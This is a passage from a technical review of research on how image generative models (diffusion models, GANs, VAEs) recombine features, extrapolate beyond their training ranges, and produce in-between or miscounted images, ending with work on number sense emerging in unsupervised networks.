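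The score for a request was the product of three probabilities, which classifiers estimated for the shape, the colour and the size. If each rises from 0.7 to 0.9, their average rises by 20 percentage points, while their product goes from 0.34 to 0.73, almost twice as much. Okawa and colleagues call this *multiplicative emergence* and illustrate it with a small calculation. Suppose a task needs n separate abilities, and the model acquires each of them with probability p in any training step and never loses it. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

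P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ,

and the number of steps needed to reach a probability P* is

t* = log(1 − P*^(1/n)) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

With p = 0.05 and P* = 0.9, one ability takes 45 steps, three take 66 and ten take 89. More complicated combinations are therefore learned later, but the delay grows slowly, and the rise is steeper.

The calculation assumes that the abilities develop independently, which may not be true of a real network. The rise is also abrupt partly because the score is a product, which can jump while its factors improve steadily. The product is the right measure for anyone who needs a small blue triangle and can't use a red one. The separate curves are better for studying how the network learns, and they show that it learned colour last, which held down the product.

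Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of images of a class in the training set from 0 to 300. About 10 large blue circles were enough for the model to learn to change colour quickly, but the threshold for learning to change shape was higher. They suggest that people who filter harmful material out of training data might not have to remove every example, as long as the number left is below the threshold. The threshold differed so much between colour and shape that it is hard to predict for other concepts.

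In another training set, small objects were always triangles. When the researchers requested small circles, the model drew small triangles. The data were consistent with that part of the code meaning either "small" or "small triangle", and the model learned the wrong meaning. Further training did not fix this. Adding large blue triangles did not correct the error, and adding small circles made the model forget combinations it had already learned.

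On celebrity portraits described by gender, smile and hair colour, the results only partly followed the order of distance from the training data. Accuracy generally rose for combinations at distance 1 before those at distance 2, but the model learned one unseen combination earlier than the training classes. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the unequal numbers of women and men in the data.

### Abilities that a prompt does not yet elicit

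When a model fails to draw a requested combination, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but the request fails to trigger it. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) compares the second case to a bilingual person who usually speaks one language. A listener who never prompts the other language would underestimate what the person can do.

They trained diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and requested small blue circles. They also varied how strongly each property affected the picture, by making the red and the blue more or less different, or the two sizes more or less different. They call this the *concept signal*. For a property zᵢ and a program G that draws the images, it is

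σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|,

the amount by which the image changes when the property changes. The stronger the signal, the fewer training steps the model needed to reach 80% accuracy on the unseen class.

Midway through training, a model asked for small blue circles tended to draw a class it had seen in training that matched the request only in the property with the stronger signal. When size had the stronger signal, it drew small red circles, and when colour did, it drew large blue ones. Park and colleagues call this *concept memorization*. Later in training, the output turned suddenly towards the correct class.

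Around the time of that turn, the researchers could already produce small blue circles by changing the model's internal activity directly, but the ordinary code did not produce them until substantially later. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Producing the output through an internal change is stronger evidence of a hidden ability when the change is simple, because an elaborate change could supply part of the answer. Park and colleagues hypothesize that this extends to large models.

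Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-By Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, explain the order of learning with a task simple enough to solve mathematically. A network learns to copy points from s clusters, each of which lies along its own axis and represents one concept. The distance of cluster p from the origin, μₚ, stands for the strength of its signal, and σₚ for the variety of the data along that axis. The test point combines all the cluster centres. In a linear network with one layer, the error along axis p shrinks exponentially at the rate

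aₚ = σₚ² + μₚ²/s.

With two clusters at distances 1 and 2 and a σ of 0.05, the rates are about 0.5 and 2.0, so the network learns the stronger concept four times as fast. More variety also speeds up learning. In deeper networks, the output can move towards the unseen combination at first, then turn towards the training cluster with the strongest signal, and then return. Yang and colleagues predicted this detour from a two-layer network and then observed it in a diffusion model, where accuracy on unseen combinations rose, fell and rose again. Testing a model only once during training could therefore give a misleading result.

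In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) produced held-out combinations of coloured digits and facial attributes by combining peaks in the distribution that a diffusion model had learned.

### Continuous and categorical outputs

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) found a large difference in how two models recombine features, whereas the 2018 tests had suggested that different learners do this in much the same way. The paper compared DiT, a diffusion model built on the transformer (the network design behind most language models), with MaskGIT, which divides an image into patches and represents each one by an entry from a fixed codebook. During training, MaskGIT learns to fill in hidden patches by choosing the right entries. Its output is *categorical*,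 meaning that entry 17 is no closer to entry 18 than to entry 400. DiT predicts continuous numbers, so its training penalizes small errors less than large ones.

The two systems differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues changed one thing at a time, using the same kind of shape pictures as Okawa and colleagues. DiT recombined properties whether or not its image compressor was built around a codebook. MAR, which learns from hidden patches but predicts continuous values by diffusion, also succeeded, so hiding patches was not the obstacle. The largest improvement came from switching from MaskGIT to GIVT, a similar model that predicts continuous values without diffusion.

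They repeated the comparison with models that generate an image patch by patch in a fixed order. On familiar combinations, the categorical version scored 86.7% and the continuous one 90.2%. At distance 1 the scores were 38.5% and 64.1%, and at distance 2 they were 6.2% and 46.9%. Guessing three two-valued properties at random would give 12.5%, so the categorical model's 6.2% suggests it systematically drew something else.

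MaskGIT still failed at distance 2 across a sweep of learning rates, network depths, batch sizes and training lengths, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation. However, each objective works only with its own kind of input, and Farid and colleagues treat the two as one factor, so they can only speculate about why continuous outputs help. Training MaskGIT to also predict its own continuous internal activity for hidden patches improved its results, particularly at distance 2, but did not close the gap.

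DiT reliably learned to produce the unseen combinations when its labels gave exact values of size and colour, but it failed on some when it had only two-way labels such as "large" and "small". When the researchers randomly left out each label 10% of the time during training, DiT usually failed on them, even when later requests included every label. For instance, a request for a large blue triangle could produce a large red one.

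The evidence beyond simple pictures is preliminary. In a model of driving videos, the continuous version was more than twice as likely as the categorical one to produce left or right turns in unseen lighting conditions, but both had modest accuracy. In a card arithmetic task, a language model solved 12.3% of problems that combined two rules when it reasoned in continuous internal states, and 4.9% when it reasoned in words.

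### Values outside the training range

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS 2026) is the most systematic study of this kind so far. It uses the Visual Generative Lab, a set of programs the team developed at Princeton, to test six "skills": size, position, rotation, count, shape and colour. A program draws the training images, mostly 64 by 64 pixels, and the model receives the exact value of each skill. The standard model is a small diffusion transformer (DiT) with 22 million parameters, trained from scratch on 10,000 images per skill.

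Fixed rules score the output:

- **Size:** the drawn circle and the correct one overlap by at least 90%, which allows an error of about 5% in the radius.
- **Position:** the centre lies within 2 pixels of the requested point.
- **Rotation:** the angle of an arrow is within 5 degrees.
- **Count:** the number of separate objects is exactly right.
- **Shape and colour:** the closest template or palette colour is the requested one.

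These rules gave a perfect score to correctly drawn images in the main tests, so errors in the results come from the model or from unusual images that the rules misread.

The standard model scored 100% on the four numerical skills for values in the training set. The table gives the average scores for other values.

| Skill | Training range | Values tested outside it | Unseen values inside | Values outside |
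|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (radius) | 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | up to 18 pixels from the centre in each direction | at least 4 pixels further out | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | all other whole degrees | 100% | 68.0% |
| Count | 2 to 7 objects | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | not applicable | 52.5% |

For size, all three training runs succeeded up to a radius of 24 and failed at 27 and above. Below the training range, they succeeded at 3 and failed at 1. Large circles became squarish. The limits shifted when the researchers trained on other ranges, so they do not reflect a fixed maximum size the network can draw. For position, accuracy fell from 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the range to 11% at 5.8 pixels, and the circles appeared too close to the centre.

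To check whether the model just copies the nearest value from its training data, Sethi and colleagues worked out how a program that always does so would perform. It would score 7.1% on size, 11.2% on rotation and 0% on position and count. The model did better on all four, so it learned something about how to extend the skills beyond the training data.

The table is a less reliable guide to how much the model learned, because the scores depend on how far the test values lie outside the training range. When the researchers stopped testing at a radius of 25 instead of 30, the same kind of model scored about 78% on size. They also compared skills at equal distances, measured as a fraction of each training range. At distances up to a sixth of the range, size was perfect in every run, while rotation averaged 68.0% and position 29.7%. Count had no test value that close, so the similar totals for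 size and count are a coincidence of the test design.

With a similar number of training steps, increasing the training set from 10,000 images to 20,000, 40,000 or 80,000 did not change the results on any of the four skills, apart from variation between runs.

Earlier work found that GANs and VAEs trained on images of six dots draw anything from four to nine. The diffusion model drew every requested number from two to seven correctly, but only when the dots were small and sat on a widely spaced grid, and the model trained three times as long as for the other skills. With larger circles at random positions and the usual amount of training, it drew only 54.7% of the trained numbers correctly. A neural generator can therefore avoid miscounting, but how much it miscounts depends heavily on the layout. Outside the range of two to seven, one of the three runs failed on 1, 8 and 9 but correctly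 left the picture empty for 0. Another run usually managed 1, 8 and 9 but drew one to three objects when asked for none.

### Ten runs, three kinds of behaviour

For rotation, Sethi and colleagues trained the standard model ten times, changing only the random seed. The runs were practically indistinguishable inside the training range, with an average error of 0.3 degrees, but fell into three groups outside it.

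| Behaviour outside the range | Runs | Average error | Within 5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate at all angles | 4 | under 2° | 99.9–100% |
| Moderate errors | 3 | 8–15° | 32–63% |
| Collapse near 0° | 3 | 43–59° | 37–53% |

At 0 degrees, the angle furthest from the training range, a collapsed run could produce X-shaped blobs instead of arrows.

The average of 68.0% describes none of the ten runs well. The pass mark also hides the difference between runs with moderate errors and runs that collapse, since those groups average 45.7% and 47.7%. If 40% of runs generally succeed, there is about a one in five chance that all three runs in a small study fail, which might lead researchers to conclude that the model cannot extrapolate rotation. The results for the other skills in the table come from three runs each.

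These differences complicate the claim that a probe reveals a learner's bias. These runs all used the same data and algorithm, and the data did not determine what should happen outside the training range. The algorithm's bias there is better described as a set of possible behaviours with different probabilities than as one rule. The training data still affected the outcome, since accuracy outside the range dropped to 14.7% in the one run with a training angle every 30 degrees instead of every degree.

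### Effects of the model's design

Sethi and colleagues also changed one part of the standard model at a time. The table gives average accuracy outside the training range.

| Model | Size | Rotation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.5% | 68.0% | 52.5% |
| Requested value encoded as waves | 7.1% | 26.6% | 20.4% |
| Requested value adjusts the network's activity (AdaLN) | 31.0% | 58.5% | 72.5% |
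| Compressed images instead of pixels | 7.1% | 21.2% | 48.8% |
| U-Net instead of transformer | 21.2% | 11.2% | 79.6% |
| 306 million parameters instead of 22 million | 44.5% | 62.0% | 72.1% |

No design was best at everything. The U-Net, an older convolutional design, had the highest average score on count but almost the lowest on rotation, where it matched the program that copies the nearest training value. The larger model seemed better at counting, but the runs varied so much that the gain is uncertain.

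How the requested value is encoded had a particularly strong effect. The standard model multiplies the requested number by learned weights, so a radius of 21 continues the line from 19 and 20. An encoding made of many waves doesn't follow a straight line as the number increases. For rotation, the standard model receives the sine and cosine of the angle, which are nearly the same for 359 degrees as for 0, so part of its success with rotation comes from the researchers' choice of input.

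Replacing the numbers with sentences, which a separate text model encoded, made even interpolation less accurate. In a single run, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 13.3% on unseen sizes inside the training range and from 100% to 60.9% on unseen angles. Text-to-image systems also receive requests as encoded sentences, and none of the eight pretrained systems tested followed the requested size better than chance.

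A model can pass every test within its training range and still fail just beyond it. For size and position, performance inside the range correlated only weakly with performance outside it across model designs. For rotation, every design interpolated perfectly, so performance inside the range could not predict any differences outside it.

### More combinations or more examples of each?

Sethi and colleagues studied recombination by training models on 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours. They kept the total number of images fixed, so higher coverage meant fewer images of each combination. With about 15,000 images, accuracy on the missing combinations averaged 38% at 25% coverage, 90% at 50% and 100% at 75%. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy.

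This agrees with the 2018 result that doubling the training images made no difference to the discs, although the two studies used different models and tasks. In both, adding images of combinations already in the training set did not lead the model to vary the features separately.

The researchers then varied the number of shapes and colours. When each shape appeared with two colours on average, accuracy on missing combinations was about 40%. With four colours it ranged from 59% to 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%. But they had only twelve designs, and the total number of combinations predicted accuracy about as well as the number of colours per shape.

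The diffusion models needed far fewer combinations than the GANs and VAEs, which still memorized 10 to 20 of them. Labels may partly explain this. A conditional model receives colour and shape as separate inputs, while an unconditional one has to learn from the pixels that they are separate. Farid and colleagues' finding that missing labels harm recombination supports this. But the grids also differ, since 24 combinations out of 32 leave much smaller gaps than 100 out of 2,000.

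Most other pairs of skills improved with coverage too. As coverage went from 25% to 75%, accuracy on count rose from 38.2% to 97.4% when the model combined it with colour, and accuracy on size rose from 46.3% to 99.7% when the model combined it with position. These tests isolate the effect of coverage less well, because the number of images and training steps grew with it.

Shape and count were the exception. Even at 75% coverage, the model drew the right shapes in only 10.0% of the missing combinations and the right number in 46.4%. In 79% of the images, neighbouring objects merged into one blob, so these images automatically failed the shape test. The objects stood in a row with gaps of about 2.5 pixels. This layout may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because it worked for colour and count. The shape and count grid was also the smallest, with only nine training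 combinations at 75% coverage, and the 2018 models also memorized at that number. The small number of combinations does not fully explain the result either, because with about 40 combinations of position and shape, the model still drew only 54.6% of the shapes correctly.

### Are features still independent outside the range?

Zhao and colleagues found that the share of red, the size and the location of a disc hardly affected one another. Sethi and colleagues tested a related form of independence by requesting one value out of range and the others within it. They trained one model on size, position, shape and colour together, at 75% coverage. The table gives its accuracy on each skill.

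| Request | Size | Position | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing combination, all values in range | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Size out of range | 54.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position out of range | 79.5% | 0% | 32.0% | 100% |

When the requested size was absent from training, only size accuracy fell. When the requested position was absent from training, shape accuracy fell from 100% to 32.0%, although every requested shape had appeared in training, and 65% of the images contained a malformed object that matched no shape. Colour accuracy remained perfect throughout.

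The two studies are compatible, because the 2018 test used only values that occurred in training, and the first row of the table shows the same independence within the training range. Experimenters can therefore study features one at a time within that range, as Zhao and colleagues proposed, but they cannot assume that the features stay independent when a position falls outside it. One possible reason is that the network has had little training in drawing edges at unfamiliar positions, which would distort an object's outline but not its fill colour.

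Sethi and colleagues trained the four-skill model only once. In two runs with size, position and shape, an out-of-range position lowered shape accuracy by very different amounts, to 20.4% in one run and 59.9% in the other.

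## Why models produce in-between and miscounted images

Zhao and colleagues found that a network trained on discs with 30% or 40% red drew mostly discs with 35%, and that one trained on pictures of six dots could draw seven. They measured these departures from the training data but did not identify the cause. Researchers have since proposed several mechanisms, mostly for diffusion models. Some attribute the errors to networks learning functions that are too smooth, and others to networks building each part of an image from its immediate surroundings.

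### The score function

The *score* is the direction in which probability rises fastest, together with the steepness of the rise. For a distribution p it is the gradient ∇ log p(x). A diffusion model uses it to turn noise into an image, although the network only learns to estimate the noise in a noisy image. The two are the same up to a scale factor:

s(x, t) = −ε(x, t) / √(1 − ᾱₜ),

where ε is the estimated noise at step t and 1 − ᾱₜ is the variance of the noise at that step. Removing a little of the estimated noise therefore moves the image towards more probable images.

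For two clusters on a line, the score has an exact formula. Suppose that half the data come from a bell curve centred at m and half from one centred at −m, both with standard deviation s. A single bell curve has the score (centre − x)/s², a pull towards the centre that grows with distance. With two curves, the score is the average of the two pulls, weighted by how likely it is that x came from each curve. This gives

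score(x) = (−x + m · tanh(mx/s²)) / s²,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.

If m = 0.5 and s = 0.05, the centres are one unit apart. The score is −193 at x = −0.015, zero at the midpoint and +193 at x = 0.015, so the pull switches from its strongest in one direction to its strongest in the other over 3% of the distance between the centres. It then weakens steadily, to 100 at x = 0.25 and zero at x = 0.5. Added noise widens both curves and makes the switch more gradual. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the switch takes up about a quarter of the distance, so it is abrupt only near the end of denoising.

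Neural networks tend to learn smoother functions than this. Suppose a network replaces the jump with a straight line between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. At x = 0.01 the true score is 189, but the network's score is 16. A sample at that point should move quickly towards 0.5, but the smaller score moves it slowly, so it may still be in the gap when denoising ends.

### Samples between clusters

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) named this effect *mode interpolation* in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. A mode is a cluster of likely values. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three bell curves centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, so neighbouring curves were as far apart as in the example above. They then drew 100 million samples from the model, and some fell in the gaps between the curves, where the true probability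 is practically zero.

In-between samples became rarer further from the clusters, and with more training data or more denoising steps. When the researchers moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. In a second test, with 25 clusters on a square grid and 100,000 training points, the model produced samples between nearest neighbours but not between diagonal neighbours.

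Aithal and colleagues calculated the true score for these data and found that the network's learned score was smooth where the true score jumped. When they generated samples with the true score instead, no in-between samples appeared. This is good evidence that the learned score caused the errors, at least in one or two dimensions.

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, worked out what smoothing does with two training points, at −1 and 1. Without smoothing, every sample ends at one of these points. Chen's smoothed score keeps the same pull toward each point near it, but replaces the jump between them with a straight line. The line starts at a distance δ = κ√t from each point, where √t is the standard deviation of the noise and κ sets the amount of smoothing. A sample at x in this middle region ends at x/(1 − δ), and all other samples end at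 −1 or 1.

For example, if κ = 2 and denoising begins when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then δ is 0.2 and a sample at 0.4 ends at 0.5. By Chen's formulas, about 2.3% of samples end in the gap, because that many start more than two standard deviations from their training point on the inner side.

Chen also explains why networks smooth the score. A common training technique penalizes large weights, which for a simple two-layer network amounts to penalizing sharp bends in the learned function. Chen proved that, when little noise remains, the smoothed score is close to the best compromise between accuracy and smoothness. The proof covers evenly spaced points on a line, but in Chen's experiments networks also smoothed the score without an explicit penalty and on simple curved data.

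A model with the exact score of its training set could only copy training images, so a model must depart from that score to produce anything new. Smoothing is one such departure, and it can produce useful new images as well as impossible ones.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the errors by correcting the score. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) sharpens the score between clusters using its second derivatives. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that smooth scores are also linked to errors on image data sets, and adjusts the score during sampling.

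### Repeated shapes and extra fingers

Aithal and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on pictures with up to three shapes. Each picture had three columns, for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape appeared half the time. About 5% of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice. The rate depends on the set-up, since Fu and colleagues found errors in only 0.6% of similar pictures with the same number of denoising steps.

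Mode interpolation is harder to demonstrate here. Averaging a picture of a square at the top with a picture of a square at the bottom should give two faint squares, but the model drew two solid ones. Aithal and colleagues therefore argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal activity. They used t-SNE to map the activity in the network's narrowest layer in two dimensions, and pictures with two squares lay between those with one square at the top and those with one at the bottom. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably.

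Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background, from a collection covering 190 people. The model still drew some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight fingers, so the error can occur without the hidden or tiny hands found in web photographs. But the experiment doesn't show that mode interpolation causes the error. Aithal and colleagues describe the extra fingers as analogous to the repeated squares, and they suggest mode interpolation as a possible explanation for such errors in large image generators.

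Results from Fu and colleagues suggest that repeated shapes and extra fingers may have partly different causes. Increasing one fast sampler from 25 to 100 steps, which makes it follow the learned score more accurately, reduced errors on simple shapes from 3.5% to 2.3% but did not reduce finger errors. The share of images with a miscounted hand rose from 13.0% to 14.6%, mostly because more hands were clear enough to count. Among clear hands, the error rate was 15.8% with 25 steps and 16.3% with 100.

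Aithal and colleagues also built a detector for faulty samples. At each denoising step, the program can calculate the final image the network currently predicts. This prediction settles for normal samples but keeps changing for in-between ones. The detector measures the prediction's variance over a range of steps and rejects samples whose variance exceeds a threshold.

| Data | Faulty samples removed | Correct samples kept |
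|---|---|---|
| Three clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The result for hands comes from about 130 images that the researchers labelled themselves. At those rates, the detector would be of limited use when faults are uncommon. In a batch of 1,000 hands with 140 faulty ones, it would reject 112 faulty hands and 163 correct ones.

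### Building an image from patches

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) also start from the fact that a perfect score only reproduces training images. They ask what a network does if it is as accurate as possible under two restrictions that convolutional networks roughly satisfy. Under *locality*, the score at each pixel depends only on a small patch around it. Under *equivariance*, shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

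The best score under these restrictions has an exact formula. It pulls each patch towards similar patches in the training images, whichever image or position they come from. The result is a mosaic in which neighbouring patches fit together but distant ones may come from different images. For example, if the training set contains one black image and one white image, and each patch is 3 by 3 pixels, the formula generates many black-and-white patterns. Their only constraint is that each pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

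To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the final images. The median r², the share of variation in the network's pixels that the formula accounts for, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the data set. These were small images of digits, clothes, objects and faces, and the networks had no *attention* layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other directly. The researchers also matched the patch size at each stage to the trained network, so the formula relies on some information from that network. For a network with attention, the median fell to about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only copies training images.

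The theory can explain some miscounts. Late in denoising, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so parts of a garment that are further apart do not affect each other. A patch can become part of a sleeve even if the garment already has two sleeves. The trained networks generated trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise, which is a much stricter test than producing similar errors. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) still calls the theory a potential mechanism, and the theory's assumptions exclude most large image generators because they use attention.

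### Local behaviour in networks with a global view

Attention lets a network coordinate distant parts of an image, but the network may not learn to use it that way. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, trained diffusion models on images that followed a rule about the whole picture. In one test, each image contained 8 or 16 brackets, with an even number of each kind. A model that draws each bracket at random follows this rule half the time. With 16 brackets, a convolutional network with attention did no better than random drawing, even after long training. With 8, it eventually reproduced many training images but still broke the rule in 25% of its output.

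In another test, each image contained four handwritten digits, and the top two added up to the same number as the bottom two. A diffusion transformer followed the rule in about 90% of its images, compared with 20.6% for the convolutional network with attention. But both did so almost entirely by repeating combinations from the training set. Fewer than 0.5% of their images followed the rule with a new combination.

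Lu and colleagues measured how much the output for one digit depended on that digit's own region of the noisy image. Their *local dependency ratio* is 1 if nothing outside the region matters. The ratio stayed above 0.75 for the convolutional network, but for the transformer it fell just as accuracy rose and the model began to memorize.

They attribute this to training. If every pair of symbols is statistically independent, no pair provides a clue to the rule, and the network first learns to draw each symbol separately. They proved this for a two-layer network with small starting weights and for rules that make every pair exactly independent. The bracket rule meets that condition, but the digit rule doesn't, because if the top left digit is 9, the bottom left digit is ten times as likely to be 9 as 0. The local behaviour also appears with the digit rule, and the proof doesn't explain that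 case.

### Drawing more objects than in training

Locality can also help a model draw the right number of objects. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, trained diffusion models on CLEVR scenes and requested objects at more locations than any training image contained. The models had the same network design and training images but received the locations in different forms:

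- **Full grid:** a grid over the image gave the number of objects in each cell.
- **Partial grid:** the same kind of grid marked only one object, chosen at random.
- **List:** the coordinates of all the objects appeared in random slots of a list.

Bradley then built versions in which the score at each pixel could depend only on nearby pixels and nearby requested locations. The table gives the largest number of locations each model handled successfully at least sometimes. A dash marks a case Bradley did not test.

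| Objects per training image | Full grid | Partial grid | List | Partial grid, forced locality | List, forced locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | – |
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 to 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 | – |

When trained on images with one to three objects, the full-grid model could draw seven, while the list model could draw at most three. Bradley found that the full-grid model's score depended mainly on nearby requests early in denoising, but the other two models' scores did not. This is only a correlation. Forcing locality gave better evidence of a cause, because it made failing models succeed with the same images and the same form of request. The table counts a model as successful if it succeeded "at least sometimes", so it shows what the models could do but not how reliably.

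Bradley also proved that a score is local in this sense exactly when each request controls its own separate set of pixels, independently of the rest of the image. Real scenes meet this condition only approximately, since objects can overlap. In the large image generator SDXL, each word had nearly the same influence at different positions, and the model rarely placed a horse, a dog and a cat correctly. Bradley found some separation between concepts in SDXL's internal activity, but the measure was only 1.4 to 1.6, compared with 1.42 for the pixels. Bradley calls the SDXL results preliminary.

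Bradley's findings are compatible with Kamb and Ganguli's because the tasks differ. When the request gives the location of every object, a model can draw seven objects by handling each one separately, and the total will be right. When a model has to draw exactly two sleeves without being given their locations, how it draws each part of the image has to depend on the other parts.

### Do these mechanisms explain the 2018 results?

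The GANs and VAEs of 2018 do not generate images by following a score, so none of these theories applies to them directly. The locality account is most plausible for the miscounted dots, because the total depends on the whole image. But Zhao and colleagues describe their findings as consistent across convolutional and fully connected networks, so locality built into the network is unlikely to be the whole cause. The errors were also smaller than complete independence between distant parts would produce. If an image had 100 possible places for a dot and each received one independently with a probability of 6%, the average would be six dots, but about 22% of images would have fewer than four or more than nine. The 2018 output ranged from four to nine dots, which suggests that the networks coordinated distant parts to some extent.

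A GAN can learn to draw six dots consistently, but ordinary training doesn't teach it to. *Negative Data Augmentation* (2021) reports that a GAN trained in the ordinary way on images of six dots drew anywhere from two to eight. When the training also included images of four, five and seven dots as examples of what not to generate, the GAN's output stayed at six.

This fits the idea that training is slow to pick up rules about the whole image. In the example with 100 places and always six dots, a dot in one place lowers the probability of a dot in another only from 6% to 5.05%, so pairs of places contain almost no information about the total. However, Lu and colleagues did not apply their account to GANs, and a GAN's discriminator receives the whole picture at once.

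The prototype effect, in which models trained on discs with 30% and 40% red most often produced discs with 35%, is harder to explain. Here too, built-in locality cannot be the whole cause, because fully connected networks also merged the two values. GANs and VAEs turn random numbers into images through a continuous function, so a gradual change from a 30% disc to a 40% disc has to pass through 35%. This smoothness explains why they draw some in-between discs, but not why 35% is the most common result. In the diffusion experiments, in-between samples were rare, and in Chen's formulas some samples always end exactly at the training points, however strong the smoothing. Neither Chen nor Aithal and colleagues claim to explain the prototype effect.

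The distance between clusters could explain the difference. Neighbouring clusters in the experiment by Aithal and colleagues were 20 standard deviations apart, whereas the responses to 30% and 40% red were only about three standard deviations apart, judging by the 2018 plots. The two groups of discs are not clearly separate in pixels either. A 30% disc and a 40% disc in the same place may differ over only a tenth of their area, while two 30% discs in different places can differ completely.

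A network that does not pick up such a small difference might treat all the discs as one group. A single bell curve with the same average and spread as the training values is centred at 35%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Its peak is about 8% of the discs per percentage point of red, which is close to the observed peak and about twice what the separate responses predict. This comparison relies on a rough reading of the 2018 plot, and it does not explain why the network would merge the groups. Training a diffusion model on the same discs would show whether the peak at 35% also appears in a model that follows a score, but none of these papers reports that experiment.

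## The case that number sense emerges from learning with limited capacity

An image generator trained only on pictures of six dots may draw seven, and people make similar errors when they estimate without counting. Some researchers, many of them at the University of Padova, argue that a network that only learns to reconstruct pictures also comes to represent number, because number is a useful summary of a scene. They think its errors resemble human ones because both the network and the brain can keep only a limited amount of information about each scene.

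Zorzi and Testolin (2018) argue in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* that the number of objects is one of the hidden factors behind the wide variation among pictures of sets of objects. A network that has to describe such pictures compactly therefore benefits from representing number, even if nobody labels the pictures. Zorzi and Testolin accept that some things are innate, such as the layout of the early visual system and a general ability to learn, but see no need for an innate representation of number.

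Zorzi and Testolin's account has to fit the evidence from infants. Newborns can tell two sets apart if one has three times as many items as the other. Six-month-olds can do so at a ratio of 1 to 2, ten-month-olds at 2 to 3, and toddlers of two and a half at 3 to 4. Many psychologists take the early ability as a sign of an inborn number faculty, while Zorzi and Testolin emphasize the improvement with age, which learning could explain.

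### Number detectors in a network without labels

The best-known evidence comes from Stoianov and Zorzi (2012), in *Emergence of a ‘visual number sense’ in hierarchical generative models*. They trained a network on 51,200 black-and-white images, each with up to 32 objects of varying size in random places. The network had two layers of units above the pixels, and training adjusted its connections so that it reproduced each image more accurately. It received no information about number. Testolin and Zorzi (2016), in *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks*, consider this kind of learning more realistic than learning from labels, because people don't receive a correct answer with everything they see.

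Stoianov and Zorzi then examined how each unit in the second layer responded to the number of objects and to their total area. Some units responded strongly to number and hardly at all to area, and others did the reverse. The average activity of the first group, the "numerosity detectors", followed the logarithm of the number closely (R² = 0.82) and stayed the same when the total area changed. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area of the monkey brain respond to number similarly.

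The researchers also worked out how the detectors compute number. Most units in the first layer respond to a small spot that differs from its surroundings, and together they cover the whole image. A numerosity detector adds up the activity of many such units in one region. This sum depends on the size of the objects as well as their number, but inhibition from a few first-layer units that track total area corrects for size. The network therefore doesn't have to isolate each object or rescale it to a standard size, which were steps in some earlier theories.

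To measure how precise this code was, Stoianov and Zorzi trained a linear readout on the second layer's activity to classify whether a picture contained more objects than a reference number, either 8 or 16. It classified 93% of 51,200 new pictures correctly. Plotted against the ratio between the picture's number and the reference, its response curves for 8 and 16 coincided, as Weber's law predicts. The Weber fraction was 0.15, which is within the usual range for adults. By their rule of thumb, an observer can be about 95% sure that a number differs from the reference when the difference is twice this fraction, or 30%, so a reference of 16 would require about 21 objects.

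### Precision improves with experience

Zorzi and Testolin used a similar network to study development. They gave it fixed spot detectors in the first layer and random connections in the second, and measured its precision repeatedly during training. The Weber fraction fell from about 0.35 to 0.20. The starting value is surprisingly good for a network with random connections, and it is unclear what the readout was picking up at that stage. But learning clearly improved the code, and it made the network's answers much less sensitive to misleading differences in size.

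Testolin, Zou and McClelland (2020), in *Numerosity discrimination in deep neural networks*, made training more like human development. Earlier networks of this kind trained one layer fully before starting the next. In this network, every layer learned a little from each picture, and training lasted for 2.8 million pictures, or about 300 a day for 25 years. Sensitivity to number again improved gradually.

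Testolin, Zou and McClelland also addressed a weakness of the 2012 experiment, in which every number from 1 to 32 was equally common. In everyday scenes, small sets are far more common than large ones. They took photographs in which the objects had already been marked, replaced each object with a white rectangle and trained the network on the results. The network still became sensitive to number, so the even spread of numbers in the artificial pictures is not essential, although the training statistics affected how sensitive it became.

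### Measuring capacity

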